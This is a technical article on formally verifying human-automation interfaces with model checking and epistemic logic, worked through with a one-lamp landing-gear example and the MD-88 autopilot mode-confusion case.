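# Formal verification of human-automation interaction using epistemic logic and model checking

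## Operators, automation and what a model checker can prove

In formal verification of human-automation interaction, analysts describe a machine, its display and sometimes its operator as a mathematical model, then use software to prove that the model has or lacks a desirable property. The operator might be a pilot with the autopilot engaged, a nurse programming an infusion pump or a controller watching traffic on a screen. Operators rarely see the machinery itself, so they infer what it is doing from lamps, numbers and messages. The two main tools are model checking, an automatic search through every situation the model can reach, and epistemic logic, a language for statements about what somebody knows. Together, they let an analyst check, before anyone builds the machine, whether the display will ever leave the operator without a fact that the job requires.

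### Why working machines surprise capable people

The methods address failures in which no component breaks. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, collected the questions pilots asked when describing incidents with cockpit automation, such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" In their usage, an automation surprise occurs when the automation does something the crew did not expect, or fails to do something they did. For example, an aircraft stays level after passing the point where its descent should begin.

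Many surprises arise from confusion about the machine's mode, the setting that determines how it behaves and responds to a given input. Mode confusion means that the operator thinks the machine is in a different mode from the one it is in. For example, a pilot may expect the autopilot to level off at the assigned altitude when it is in a mode that will keep climbing. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, from *Behind Human Error*, points out that a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the configuration and a system that interprets the same input differently in different configurations. The confusion can last for some time before the aircraft's behaviour exposes it and surprises the pilot, and sometimes it is never exposed.

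Situation awareness, a broader concept, is the operator's understanding of what is happening and what will happen next. IEEE's *Situational Awareness* summarises the usual account, Mica Endsley's, which has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. A pilot reaches all three by reading the altitude, realising that the aircraft is below its cleared path and foreseeing that it will hit high ground in two minutes.

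Some modes are effectively hidden from the pilot. On the Boeing 737 an electric motor can trim the aircraft nose-down, and a switch at the base of the control column stops the motor if the pilot pulls the column back. *Analyses of the Boeing 737MAX Accidents* (Barshi, Degani and colleagues, 2023) models how this changed when Boeing added MCAS, a flight-control program, to the MAX version. Pulling back stops the motor if the autopilot is trimming the nose down, but not if MCAS is, because the design disables the switch while MCAS is active. A pilot who does not know which one is trimming cannot predict whether pulling back will stop the motor, although the designer can predict the system's behaviour completely. The crew of the first MAX to crash did not know that MCAS existed.

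Other modes do appear on the display but change without a command from the pilot. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG, a joint working group of the US aviation regulator and the industry that reported in 2013, describes an autopilot that is following a computed descent path, cannot hold that path with the selected settings, and switches to holding a speed instead. Airlines told the group that such changes are common. Some had tried to fix the problem by having pilots call out every mode change, but others found this burdensome and distracting, and the group judged the countermeasures only partly successful. Reports from observers on ordinary flights showed that crews could follow the callout procedures and still become confused. The crews that avoided problems had worked out beforehand what a mode selection would lead to. Investigators had cited mode selection errors in 27% of the accidents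 the group reviewed.

The pilot's own timing can cause the same problem. In *Automation Surprises*, Trescott (2026) warns readers of *FLYING* magazine against activating a procedure or presetting an altitude too early, because the avionics will act on the entry when the pilot is no longer thinking about it.

According to Woods and Sarter, automation is most likely to surprise its users when it acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the users have gaps in their mental model of how it behaves, and feedback about its activity is weak. They also observed that when the automation does something unexpected, crews usually notice from the aircraft's behavior rather than from the displays. By then, the aircraft may already have flown through the target altitude, and the crew may have little time to recover.

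Most of the evidence is against blaming automation surprises on weak pilots. In *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises*, Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe (2017) asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation behaved unexpectedly. Depending on the event, between 19% and 86% gave a complete and correct explanation. Understanding fell as the automation grew more complex, and it had no relation to flight experience, experience with automation or the source of the pilot's training. In *Automation surprise*, a survey of 200 Dutch airline pilots, de Boer and Hurts (2017) found surprises more prevalent among pilots with fewer flying hours. The two results can both be right, since explaining an event at leisure is a different task from avoiding one in flight. De Boer and Hurts still attribute surprises more to complex systems and interfaces than to cognitive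 error. They put the average at about three surprises per pilot per year, with an undesired aircraft state in fewer than 10% of the cases they reviewed. Their count necessarily leaves out confusions that pilots never noticed.

### A landing gear with one lamp

Of these causes, a display that looks the same in two different situations is the easiest to treat mathematically, because identifying the problem requires no theory of attention or memory. A toy example is enough to introduce the mathematics.

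Take an aircraft whose landing gear is up, in transit or locked down. The cockpit has a single gear lamp, which is on only when the gear is up. (Real cockpits do better than this.) A state of the model is one value for each of its variables, here the gear position and the lamp. A transition is a permitted step from one state to another. The model starts in cruise, with the gear up, and has these transitions:

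| Gear now | Lamp | Gear at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| up | on | up, or in transit |
| in transit | off | in transit, or locked, or up |
| locked | off | locked, or in transit |

The gear can stay in transit for an unlimited number of steps, so the model allows for a gear that jams halfway. The gear can also go back up before it locks, as it would if the pilot changed their mind and retracted it.

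Three gear positions and two lamp settings make six combinations. Only three are reachable, meaning that some sequence of transitions leads to them from the start. No sequence leads to a locked gear with the lamp on.

A model checker is a program that decides whether a stated property holds in a model. To check a simple property, it can test the starting state, then every state one transition away, then their successors, and so on until it finds no new states. In the gear model this takes very little time. The search finds "in transit" from "up", "locked" from "in transit", and nothing new from "locked". If every state passes, the search has proved that the property holds. If a state fails, the checker returns a counterexample, which is the sequence of states leading from the start to the failure.

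Suppose a designer assumes that the gear is safe when the lamp is off, and states this as the property "whenever the lamp is off, the gear is locked". The checker returns a two-state counterexample in which the gear is up with the lamp on, then in transit with the lamp off. Much of the method's practical appeal is that it gives the designer a concrete sequence of events to examine.

The same fault has turned up in a model of real equipment. *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction* (Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, 2013) describes an infusion pump that could show any of three messages on the top line of its screen while delivering a drug. Analysts checked whether the pump was delivering when, and only when, one of those messages was showing. They found a counterexample in which someone presses a function key and another message replaces the one on the top line while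 the drug keeps flowing.

### Always, possibly, until

Properties like these need a notation that can express time, which a temporal logic provides. The operators below belong to computation tree logic (CTL), which represents the future as a branching tree of paths. The other common form, linear temporal logic (LTL), describes one path at a time. In CTL, A means "on all paths" and E means "on at least one path".

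AG p means that p holds in every state on every path, in other words always. The designer's assumption about the dark lamp becomes

AG (lamp = off ⇒ gear = locked)

and is false, as the counterexample shows. The weaker claim AG (lamp = off ⇒ gear ≠ up) is true. So is AG (lamp = on ⇔ gear = up), which restates how the lamp works.

EF p expresses reachability, meaning that some path leads to a state where p holds. From the starting state, EF (gear = locked) is true because one path runs from up through in transit to locked. People new to the notation tend to read too much into this formula, which does not guarantee that the gear will lock. On another path the gear jams in transit forever, so the stronger formula AF (gear = locked), which requires the gear to lock eventually on every path, is false.

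The operators can be nested. AG (EF (gear = locked)) means that from every state the aircraft can reach, a locked gear is still possible, which is true in this model. Designers check such formulas to confirm that an interface has no dead ends. Bolton and colleagues describe a study of a syringe pump with 54 interface states. The analysts generated a formula of this kind for each pair of states, or 2,862 formulas if each ordered pair had its own, and all of them held.

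A path satisfies p U q ("p until q") if q holds at some step and p holds at every step before that. The formula E[gear = up U gear = locked] is true if the gear can remain up until the step at which it is locked. It is false in the starting state because every route to "locked" passes through "in transit". When the gear is in transit, E[gear = in transit U gear = locked] is true. Replacing E with A makes it false, since the gear might jam or go back up.

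### What the pilot knows

None of these formulas includes the pilot. AG (lamp = off ⇒ gear = locked) comes close, since it would justify concluding from a dark lamp that the gear is locked, but it does not represent an agent who draws that conclusion. Epistemic logic adds an operator K, for "knows", and defines it through the states that an agent cannot tell apart.

The definition of knowledge relies on the agent's local state, which is all the information the agent has at one moment. In *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, Moses and Shamo (2013) state that an agent can distinguish two states of the whole system exactly when its local state differs between them. The pilot knows a fact if it holds in every reachable state that looks the same to the pilot as the current one.

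In the gear model, the pilot's local state is just the state of the lamp. When the lamp is on, only one reachable state fits, so the pilot knows that the gear is up. When the lamp is off, two states fit: in transit and locked. The pilot doesn't know which of the two the gear is in, but does know that it is not up, because that is true in both.

This is a strict notion of knowledge. If the gear has locked and the pilot looks at the dark lamp and feels sure of it, the pilot is right but still does not know, because everything visible would have been the same with the gear halfway down. A pilot who feels equally sure while the gear is moving has a false belief, but K can express only that the pilot lacks knowledge, not what the pilot believes.

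Would a stopwatch help? Suppose the pilot remembers having lowered the gear lever twenty seconds ago, and the gear normally needs ten. To include this the analyst enlarges the local state with a lever position and a clock. If the gear always locks within ten seconds, the dark lamp and the clock together give knowledge. If the model lets the gear jam, they do not. The remedy is a different display. Add a second lamp that is on only when the gear is locked, and all three states look different. The requirement

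AG (gear = locked ⇒ K (gear = locked))

which means that whenever the gear is locked the pilot knows it, fails with one lamp and holds with two. Formulas of this mixed sort, with CTL's operators and K together, belong to the logic CTLK.

Moses and Shamo also consider a car's warning light for low brake fluid. While the light is off, the driver cannot tell whether fluid is leaking, and knows only that the level is not yet below the critical mark. If the light may be faulty, the driver does not know even that. Similarly, once the analyst allows for a burnt-out bulb, a dark gear lamp is compatible with all three gear positions, so the pilot knows nothing about the gear.

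### Exhaustive search, simulation and trials with people

Engineers used simulations and user trials to look for such problems long before model checking, and still do. A simulation runs a model forward along one path at a time. In a trial, engineers record what people do with the real interface or a mock-up. Both methods can miss problems because they cover only a sample of the possible situations.

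If the landing gear jams in transit once in 10,000 extensions, a simulation of 500 landings has about a 5% chance of showing a jam. A model checker considers the jam however rare it is, as long as the model includes that transition. But a plain search doesn't measure how rare the jam is, so a counterexample that will occur every week looks the same as one that will occur once in the life of the fleet.

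Trials also include people, whom the gear model leaves out entirely. Real pilots get tired, glance at the wrong lamp and see what they expect to see. Bolton and colleagues therefore make only modest claims about violations found in a model of the interface alone. Such a model contains nothing about what the operator knows or expects, so a violation shows only that confusion could arise. Someone must still consult a usability expert or run an experiment to find out whether it does.

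Model size also limits exhaustive checking. Each added yes-or-no variable can double the number of states. Ten of them could turn the three states of the gear model into about 3,000, and thirty into more than three billion. This growth, called state explosion, is why models of human-automation interaction tend to be small and abstract. Modern checkers reduce the problem by representing large sets of states as single formulas instead of listing each state, but they do not eliminate it. Continuous quantities such as airspeed are even harder to handle. In 2013 Bolton and colleagues estimated that models that treat them exactly were limited in practice to about half a dozen such variables. Theorem proving, in which an expert guides a program through a deductive proof, avoids some of these limits, but it requires a great deal of skilled labour and is less likely to reveal problems the expert had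 not thought of.

A model checker's proof applies only to the model. The formula AG (lamp = on ⇔ gear = up) is true of the table above but false in an aircraft with a dead bulb. The checker can't detect this failure because the table doesn't include the bulb. A model may also permit a step that the real hardware rules out, and the checker may then return a counterexample that can never happen. An analyst therefore needs to know what the model includes to interpret a "verified" result.

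### How the field developed

Model checking was already established for computer hardware when researchers began to apply formal analysis to mode confusion in the late 1990s. Nancy Leveson and colleagues listed design features associated with mode confusion, including indirect mode changes, unintended side effects and inconsistent behaviour, and others looked for these features in formal models of flight guidance systems and medical devices. Later work, described by Bolton and colleagues, also modelled the operator. Asaf Degani, John Rushby and others compared a model of the pilot's understanding with a model of the automation and searched for states in which the two disagreed. Rushby's group used a model checker in this way to find mode problems in the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. Another group modelled what users know about reaching their goals, and applied this to an electric wheelchair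 and a telephone system. The knowledge-based approach dates from about 2013, when Moses and Shamo took a theory that computer scientists had used mainly for systems without people, such as networks of communicating computers, and applied it to an operator at a display. They could then express, in the same notation, what an operator must know to control a system and what the operator can know from the interface.

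## Choosing the question, the property and the logic

An analyst must first decide what to ask about the machine. The question determines how much of the operator the model must include, which in turn determines the logic. Checking whether an autopilot can change mode on its own requires no model of the pilot beyond the buttons the pilot can press. Checking whether the pilot knows about the change requires at least a record of what the pilot can see and a logic that includes the knowledge operator K.

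The table below gives a formula for each of five common questions, written for the landing gear with one lamp. They use some variables that the earlier model lacked:

- cmd is the lever movement (lower, raise or none) that led to the current state. Lowering the lever always starts a raised gear moving, raising it always releases a locked gear, and nothing else does either.
- thinks is the position the pilot believes the gear to be in.
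- commit is true at the moment the pilot commits to landing.
- touchdown is true when the aircraft meets the runway.

CTL also has two operators for single steps. AX p means p holds at the next step on every path, and EX p means p holds at the next step on at least one path.

| Question | What the model contains of the operator | Logic | Formula for the landing gear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the machine change mode without a command? | Only the operator's inputs | CTL | AG (gear = locked ⇒ AX (gear ≠ locked ⇒ cmd = raise)) |
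| Does the operator's picture of the machine predict it? | A mental model that runs alongside the machine | CTL | AG (thinks = gear) |
| Does the correct procedure, or a slip in it, reach a hazard? | A task model: the steps, their order and the slips allowed | CTL | AG ¬(touchdown ∧ gear ≠ locked) |
| Does the operator know a fact when it matters? | The local state, here the lamp | CTLK | AG (commit ⇒ K (gear = locked)) |
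| How strongly does the operator believe it? | The local state and a way to weigh the states that look alike | CTLK with degrees of belief | EF (gear = in transit ∧ B<0.05 (gear = in transit)) |

The formulas marked CTL could be written equally well in LTL. The gear's position serves as the mode here, and the mode-change formula is true because only the lever can release a locked gear in the model. If the analyst adds a hydraulic leak that can also release the lock, the checker returns a run in which the gear starts to move with the lever untouched. The formula for the pilot's mental picture fails if the pilot takes a dark lamp to mean that the gear is locked.

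The touchdown formula is of little use without a task model. If nothing constrains the pilot, the checker will return a valid but unhelpful counterexample in which the pilot never lowers the gear. With a task model, the analyst can check the same formula against the procedure as written and then with a step left out.

In the last row, B<0.05 means that the pilot's degree of belief is below 0.05. Raimondi, in *Using multi-agent systems to go beyond temporal patterns verification*, gives a formula of this form for a stalled aircraft and notes that the 5% threshold is arbitrary. When the lamp is dark, the pilot cannot tell two states apart, and the gear is in transit in one of them. Giving the two states equal weight makes the degree of belief one half, so the formula is false.

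Bolton and colleagues judge that checking a mental model together with the machine scales less well than checking the interface alone. Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, make the same point about task models, which include parts of the system beyond the interface. They also found very little work that applied epistemic logic to human operators, and only a few tools that could handle knowledge and time together. Because more detailed operator models are harder to check, an analyst should use the smallest one that still answers the question.

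### Knowing before acting

The formula AG (commit ⇒ K (gear = locked)) is a knowledge precondition. It requires that whenever the pilot commits to landing, the pilot knows that the gear is locked. This is stronger than the plain safety requirement AG (commit ⇒ gear = locked). Suppose that in every run of the one-lamp model the pilot happens to commit only when the gear is locked. The plain requirement is then true even though the pilot has only been lucky, but the precondition is false because a dark lamp is not enough for the pilot to know that the gear is locked.

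The precondition is also easier for the designer to meet than the requirement that the pilot know the gear is locked whenever it is locked. An indicator that lights only while the pilot presses a button would be enough, as long as the pilot presses it before committing. A permanent second lamp would also be enough, but only if the pilot uses it. If the pilot still commits as soon as the old lamp goes dark, the precondition fails as before.

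Raimondi uses a formula of the same shape for a puzzle about three cryptographers at dinner, who want to find out whether one of them has paid the bill without learning who. The formula specifies both what a cryptographer who did not pay must know and what they must not know. After all the announcements, they must know either that nobody paid or that one of the others did, and in the second case they must not know which one.

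If the analyst allows commit only in states where the gear is locked, and also counts commit as part of the pilot's local state, the pilot appears to learn the gear's position by committing. The precondition then passes even with one lamp. In the interpreted systems that Raimondi describes, the actions open to an agent depend only on its local state. An analyst who follows this rule has to define the pilot's decision in terms of the lamps, which removes the false knowledge.

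### Families of interface property

Analysts rarely need to write a formula from scratch, because researchers have collected reusable templates. In 1995 Gregory Abowd, Hung-Ming Wang and Andrew Monk proposed CTL templates for checking properties such as whether a dialogue can deadlock and whether a user can complete a task from the starting state. Fabio Paternò proposed templates for reachability, visibility and tasks in a related logic that describes actions instead of states.

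Campos and Harrison reviewed both approaches in *Formally Verifying Interactive Systems* (1997) and sorted interface properties into three classes. Visibility covers what the interface shows, reachability what the user can do with it, and reliability whether it behaves dependably, for example whether an event always has the same effect in a given mode. Bolton and colleagues credit Campos and Harrison with a fourth class, for tasks, but they attribute it to Paternò in their review.

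*Systematic analysis of control panel interfaces using formal tools* (Campos and Harrison, 2008) later presented patterns for feedback, consistency and undo. The table applies one pattern from each family to the gear.

| Family | What it requires | Formula for the landing gear | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability | The user can get from one state to another | AG (gear = up ⇒ EF (gear = locked)) | True |
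| Visibility | The display matches the machine's state | AG (gear = locked ⇔ lamp = off) | False: the lamp is also off in transit |
| Feedback | An action changes something the user can see | AG ((gear = locked ∧ lamp = off) ⇒ AX (cmd = raise ⇒ lamp = on)) | False: the lamp stays off as the gear unlocks |
| Consistency | An action always has the same effect | AG (gear = locked ⇒ AX (cmd = raise ⇒ gear = in transit)) | True |
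| Undo | One further step can restore the earlier state | AG (gear = locked ⇒ AX (cmd = raise ⇒ EX (gear = locked))) | True |

A weaker form of undo, reversibility, replaces EX with EF, so that the user may take any number of steps to get back.

Researchers have used these patterns to find faults in real products. Campos and Harrison modelled the air-conditioning panel of a 2001 Toyota Corolla and checked four similar-looking buttons that a driver would expect to work as on/off switches. With the system on, three did. The fourth, for automatic mode, could turn the mode on but not off.

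In *Verification Templates for the Analysis of User Interface Software Design*, Harrison, Masci and Campos later rewrote the patterns for a theorem prover and applied them to a commercial infusion pump. Their reversibility check showed that the pump's up and down keys did not always cancel each other out. Pressing up and then down at a rate of 99.9 left the rate at 99, and doing the same with the faster pair of keys at 99 left it at 90. A later version of the pump's software fixed this.

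However, a failed pattern does not always indicate a fault. In *Formal Verification of a Space System's User Interface with the IVY workbench*, Campos, Sousa and colleagues studied the ground system that prepares a Brazilian satellite launcher for flight. They checked whether the button for a panel changes colour when a reading on that panel goes out of range. The check failed for yellow because another reading might already have turned the button yellow. The operators explained that the colour was only meant as a general call to attention, so the pattern was stricter than they needed.

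### Formulas that pass for the wrong reason

Mistakes in formulas that turn out true are hard to notice, because the checker simply reports success and returns no counterexample.

An implication is true wherever its condition is false, so it is true throughout a model in which the condition never arises. Logicians call this vacuous truth. For example, in the launcher study, Campos and colleagues wanted to know whether operators could always get help, and began with the formula "whenever the operator presses the help button, the help panel appears". The formula was true, but it didn't show whether there was always a help button to press. When they required the button to be available as well, the formula failed. Checking the 23 panels one by one revealed five with no access to help, all involved in locking the system, logging in or logging out. Domain experts decided that help was unnecessary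 on the logout panel.

Campos and Harrison had the same problem with their car panel. They checked whether the automatic-mode button would undo the effect of the mode button, which changes where the air flows. The check failed for every airflow setting but one. That one passed because their model mistakenly had no step in which the driver pressed the mode button, so there was nothing to undo. One version of their undo pattern guards against part of this problem by also requiring that the undoing action be available.

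The simplest test for vacuous truth is to check that the condition can occur, which for the landing precondition means checking EF commit. This catches a problem in the one-lamp cockpit, where an analyst who keeps tightening the pilot's rule until the precondition passes will end up with a pilot who never lands. Another test is to negate the conclusion and check the property again. If AG (commit ⇒ K (gear = locked)) and AG (commit ⇒ ¬K (gear = locked)) are both true, the pilot never commits. Campos and colleagues negated some of the properties they had proved for a related reason. If two rules in their modelling language contradict each other about an action, the model becomes empty and anything can be proved about it.

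Another mistake is to check that an outcome is possible when the requirement is that it is inevitable. The formula EF (gear = locked) is true of a gear that can jam forever, since it only takes one run in which the gear locks. AF (gear = locked) is false of the same gear, and the counterexample shows the jam. Using AF where EF was meant is easier to catch, because a designer who only wanted to know whether the gear can lock will get a counterexample about a jam.

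LTL makes this distinction awkward, since its formulas describe every path and cannot directly express that something is merely possible. *Automatic validation and failure diagnosis of human-device interfaces using task analytic models* (Bolton, 2012) works around this by checking the claim that the user never completes the task. If the interface supports the task, the claim is false and the counterexample shows how to do it. A result of "true" means the user cannot complete the task, which is easy to misread in a long list of checks. It also comes without a trace to explain it, because no single run can show that every run fails. Bolton's remedy is to remove the task's conditions and add them back one at a time until the check no longer finds a way to complete the task.

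The third common mistake is to treat a fact as known because the display responds to it. The formula AG (gear = locked ⇒ lamp = off) is true, and a designer might read it as proof that the cockpit indicates a locked gear. But for the pilot to know from a dark lamp that the gear is locked, the converse, AG (lamp = off ⇒ gear = locked), must hold, and it is false. The analyst can expose the mistake by writing the requirement with K or by searching for two reachable states with the same display and different gear positions.

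Harrison and colleagues found a less obvious case on their infusion pump. While a nurse is setting a volume and a time, the screen shows a provisional infusion rate that the pump adopts only when the nurse presses "ok". Their formula required the pump's actual rate to be visible, and it failed, although a formula requiring only that some rate be visible would have passed. They considered the difference worth raising with clinical experts because switching the pump off at that point loses the new value.

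### Expressing knowledge without K

A small comparison shows that CTL cannot express knowledge without a new operator, even if knowledge depends only on the display and the reachable states. Raimondi makes the weaker claim that such requirements may be difficult to write in temporal logic alone.

No CTL formula means the same as K (gear = locked) in every model. Two aircraft in which a locked gear stays locked illustrate this. In aircraft A the lamp goes off when the gear starts to move, as before, while in aircraft B it stays on until the gear locks. Once the gear is locked and the lamp is off, both aircraft have the same future, in which the gear stays locked and the lamp stays off. The truth of a CTL formula in a state depends only on that state and what can follow it, so every CTL formula about the gear and the lamp has the same value in this state in both aircraft. But K (gear = locked)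 is true in B and false in A, where the lamp would also be off with the gear in transit.

For a particular model, an analyst can often work around this by checking the property from the initial state and listing the possible display readings. The landing precondition becomes a list with one entry for each reading. Each entry requires that either the pilot never commits while the display shows that reading, or the gear is locked in every reachable state that shows it. One lamp needs two entries, but ten independent lamps need 1,024, and the analyst has to rewrite the list whenever the display's design changes. Researchers have also found ways to reduce knowledge checks to temporal checks that the model checker NuSMV can run.

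The more usual workaround is to add a variable for what the operator thinks, such as thinks in the gear model, along with a rule for updating it. The analyst might decide that the pilot thinks the gear is locked as soon as the lamp goes off. The requirement that the pilot never be wrong about this is then an ordinary CTL formula:

AG (thinks = locked ⇒ gear = locked)

It fails as soon as the gear starts to move. Unlike K, the variable can represent a pilot who is certain but wrong, so it is well suited to studying mode confusion.

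The drawback is that the analyst must decide in advance what the pilot will believe. If the pilot instead waits ten seconds after the lamp goes dark before concluding that the gear is locked, the formula is true of any gear that always locks by then. If the pilot never draws any conclusion from a dark lamp, the formula is vacuously true. All these cases have the same cockpit and differ only in what the analyst assumes about the pilot. With K, the analyst doesn't have to choose such a rule, because the checker computes the pilot's knowledge from the display and the reachable states.

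The analyst could base the rule on what real pilots believe, but Wang and Pinto describe getting an accurate mental model from an operator as a continuing challenge. An analyst who has to guess the rule should try several, including the mistaken ones that operators have described after incidents, and report which rule produced each result.

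## Comparing the machine with the operator's picture of it

A variable like *thinks* records a single belief. The mental-model approach goes further and represents how the operator supposes the automation behaves as a second state machine, which runs alongside a model of the automation itself. Both receive the same inputs, such as button presses or the aircraft's arrival at an altitude. A model checker then searches all the combined states for one in which the two disagree. If it finds one, it returns a counterexample, which is a series of ordinary inputs that leaves the operator wrong about the automation.

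The operator's picture of the machine should be simpler than the machine itself, since people can operate equipment well without knowing all its internal modes. A missing detail matters only if some sequence of inputs makes the machine do something the operator does not expect.

### The MD-88 autopilot

The best-known example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. Everett Palmer described several flights that missed their assigned altitude. Rushby built a pair of models of one of these flights in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises* (2002).

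The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach and received clearance to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 in the altitude window, which armed altitude capture, the function that stops a climb at the selected altitude. As the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the captain switched the autopilot from a fixed rate of climb to a mode that holds a constant airspeed. Three seconds later the aircraft was close enough to 5,000 feet for the autopilot to enter ALT CAP, a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly. Entering ALT CAP also disarmed altitude capture.

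A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute. This took the autopilot out of ALT CAP, and because capture was no longer armed, nothing was left to stop the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," the captain said as the aircraft passed through its target altitude. The captain then pressed the altitude hold button, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that the autopilot had become vulnerable was the word ALT disappearing from one window of the display.

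Rushby's model of the autopilot has two variables: the pitch mode (vertical speed, airspeed, altitude hold or ALT CAP) and whether capture is armed. Six events can change them. The pilot can select any of the first three modes or press the capture button, which arms or disarms capture. The other two events are nearing the selected altitude and reaching it. The model doesn't include the altitude itself, and events can happen in any order, even a physically impossible one. Leaving out these constraints only adds behaviours, so if the two models never differ here, they won't differ in a stricter version either. If a counterexample is physically impossible, the analyst adds detail to the model.

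The pilot's picture has one variable, which records whether the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. Pressing the capture button switches it and reaching the altitude clears it. Nearing the altitude has no effect on it, because the picture leaves out ALT CAP. The autopilot will in fact stop the climb if capture is armed or if it is already in ALT CAP, so the two models agree when

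AG (expects_stop ⇔ (armed ∨ pitch = ALT CAP))

Rushby checked this with Murφ, a program that explores every reachable state. It found a violation in 0.24 seconds on a 400 MHz PC:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed | Pilot expects the climb to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | vertical speed | no | no |
| Pilot presses the capture button | vertical speed | yes | yes |
| Aircraft nears the altitude | ALT CAP | no | yes |
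| Pilot selects vertical speed | vertical speed | no | yes |

When the aircraft nears the target altitude, the pilot still correctly expects it to level off, because ALT CAP is active. Selecting vertical speed cancels ALT CAP, so the aircraft will not level off, although the pilot still expects it to.

Rushby built the model to explain the method and did not know whether it matched the real autopilot. It may not match in vertical speed mode. According to Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005), that mode does not capture the selected altitude on the MD-80, the family that includes the MD-88, whereas every climb mode in Rushby's model does. This difference would not affect the surprise, because the captain was climbing at constant airspeed when the autopilot entered ALT CAP.

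### Repairing the design and checking again

Nancy Leveson and Palmer had already found the flaw when they examined a formal specification by hand. They proposed keeping capture armed until the autopilot reaches altitude hold. Rushby made this change, ran the search again and got a new counterexample, in which the pilot arms capture and then presses altitude hold. The repaired autopilot disarms capture at that point, but the pilot still expects capture to work when the climb resumes. Leveson and Palmer had warned that their repair might interfere with other goals, but they had not reported this effect.

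Rushby then assumed that altitude hold should only suspend capture, and searched a third time. The models now differed if the pilot pressed the capture button a second time during ALT CAP. Capture disarmed, as the pilot expected, but the aircraft kept levelling off. For simplicity, Rushby made the button do nothing during ALT CAP, and the next search found no difference.

The final model has only seven states. Six are the three modes that the pilot selects, each with capture armed or not, and the seventh is ALT CAP with capture armed. The search took 0.23 seconds. None of Rushby's versions had more than 14 states or took longer than a quarter of a second. Two experts working by hand had missed a consequence of their own repair, even though a careful person could check a model this small on paper.

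Rushby also modeled a forgetful pilot by adding an event that can flip the pilot's expectation at any moment. This produced numerous errors. The errors disappeared when Rushby added a light that is on exactly when capture is armed, had the pilot consult it before every action, and required the pilot's expectation to match the machine only after the pilot's actions. The light therefore compensates for forgetting, as long as the pilot always looks at it. Rushby acknowledges that the method cannot help with failures of attention or difficulty in recalling the right mental model.

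Later studies added the physical quantities that the MD-88 model omits. Bolton and colleagues describe one in which Rushby's group reproduced a known problem with the speed protection of an older Airbus A320, using a model checker that handles continuous quantities. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (Gelman, Feigh and Rushby, 2013) combines model checking with simulation to look for automation surprises early in design.

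### Searching without a picture

Other analysts did not model the pilot's picture of the system, but searched the automation for features that tend to cause confusion. *A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion* (Butler, Miller and colleagues, 1998) does this for a business jet's flight guidance system, which compares the aircraft's measured position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and issues steering commands. The team worked from Leveson's list of error-prone features and, unusually, used a theorem prover to try to prove properties they expected to be false, such as "no mode changes without a crew input". The parts of the proofs that the prover could not complete described the exceptions. In one exception, the aircraft exceeds its speed limit while the flight director (the display of steering guidance) is off, and the system turns the flight director on and selects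 its default roll and pitch modes without any crew input.

They used the same method to find crew inputs that the system ignores, by trying to prove that every input changes a mode. An ignored input isn't necessarily a fault, since some commands make no sense in some modes.

Joshi and colleagues later applied a model checker and a theorem prover to a simplified flight guidance system. According to Bolton and colleagues, Joshi's team showed how to detect every feature on Leveson's list. The team began with nineteen known ways of entering roll mode, and their failed proofs revealed two more. They also found that a pilot who presses the flight director switch cannot always predict whether the mode display will go blank, because that depends on the other pilot's flight director, whose status appears only on the other pilot's screen. They thought this was probably a minor source of confusion.

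Searching for features can also find the MD-88 surprise, as Leveson and Palmer did by looking for mode changes that happen without a pilot's command. But that search also returns the autopilot's change from ALT CAP to altitude hold at 5,000 feet, which pilots rely on, so an expert has to separate the two. Comparing the machine with the pilot's picture returns only the change that leaves the pilot wrong, but only if the analyst has guessed that picture correctly.

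### Which disagreements matter

Operators can safely ignore many differences between the machine and their picture of it, so Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann made the test depend on the task. In their method, the analyst first sorts the machine's states into classes that the operator must tell apart. For the decision to land, a locked gear would form one class, while "up" and "in transit" could share another. The analyst then runs the machine together with the operator's model of it, which tracks the machine's state through the display.

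Degani and Heymann look for three kinds of combined state. In an error state, the machine is in one class and the user's model is in another. In a blocking state, the machine can make a mode change that the user's model lacks. In an augmenting state, the user's model includes a mode change that the machine will not make. If they find none of these, the display and the user's model are sufficient for the task. Degani, Heymann and others applied this kind of comparison to an autopilot, a cruise control and an automatic landing system.

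*Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) gives a real case of an error state. In 1992 the crew of an Airbus A320 approaching Strasbourg probably confused two descent modes. They wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, or about 1,000 feet a minute. The display read "3.3", but in the active mode this meant 3,300 feet a minute. The crash killed 87 people.

Bredereke and Lankenau define mode confusion through refinement, the relation that computer scientists use to decide whether a program meets its specification. Here the operator's picture is the specification and the machine is the implementation. A trace is a sequence of events that a system can perform. A failure is a trace together with a set of events that the system may refuse afterwards. The machine refines the picture if

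traces(machine) ⊆ traces(picture) and failures(machine) ⊆ failures(picture)

The condition on traces means that the machine never does anything the operator's picture rules out, and the condition on failures means that it never refuses anything the picture guarantees. For example, a caller who has dialled a number expects either a ringing tone or a busy tone, and either is acceptable. The machine breaks the condition on traces if the caller's own phone starts to ring, and the condition on failures if the line stays silent.

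In their definition, Bredereke and Lankenau compare the machine as the operator perceives it, through imperfect senses, with what the operator expects to perceive. They reduce both sides to the behaviour that matters for safety, and use the term "mode confusion" only when refinement fails at that level.

Bredereke and Lankenau's condition applies in only one direction, while other researchers who used model checkers had required the two models to be equivalent. The weaker condition is more sensible. A pilot who knows only that the gear takes between five and fifteen seconds to lock has a vaguer picture than the designer, but won't be surprised by a gear that locks in eight seconds. However, Bredereke and Lankenau warn that a vague picture gives the operator more possibilities to keep track of, which can lead to mistakes.

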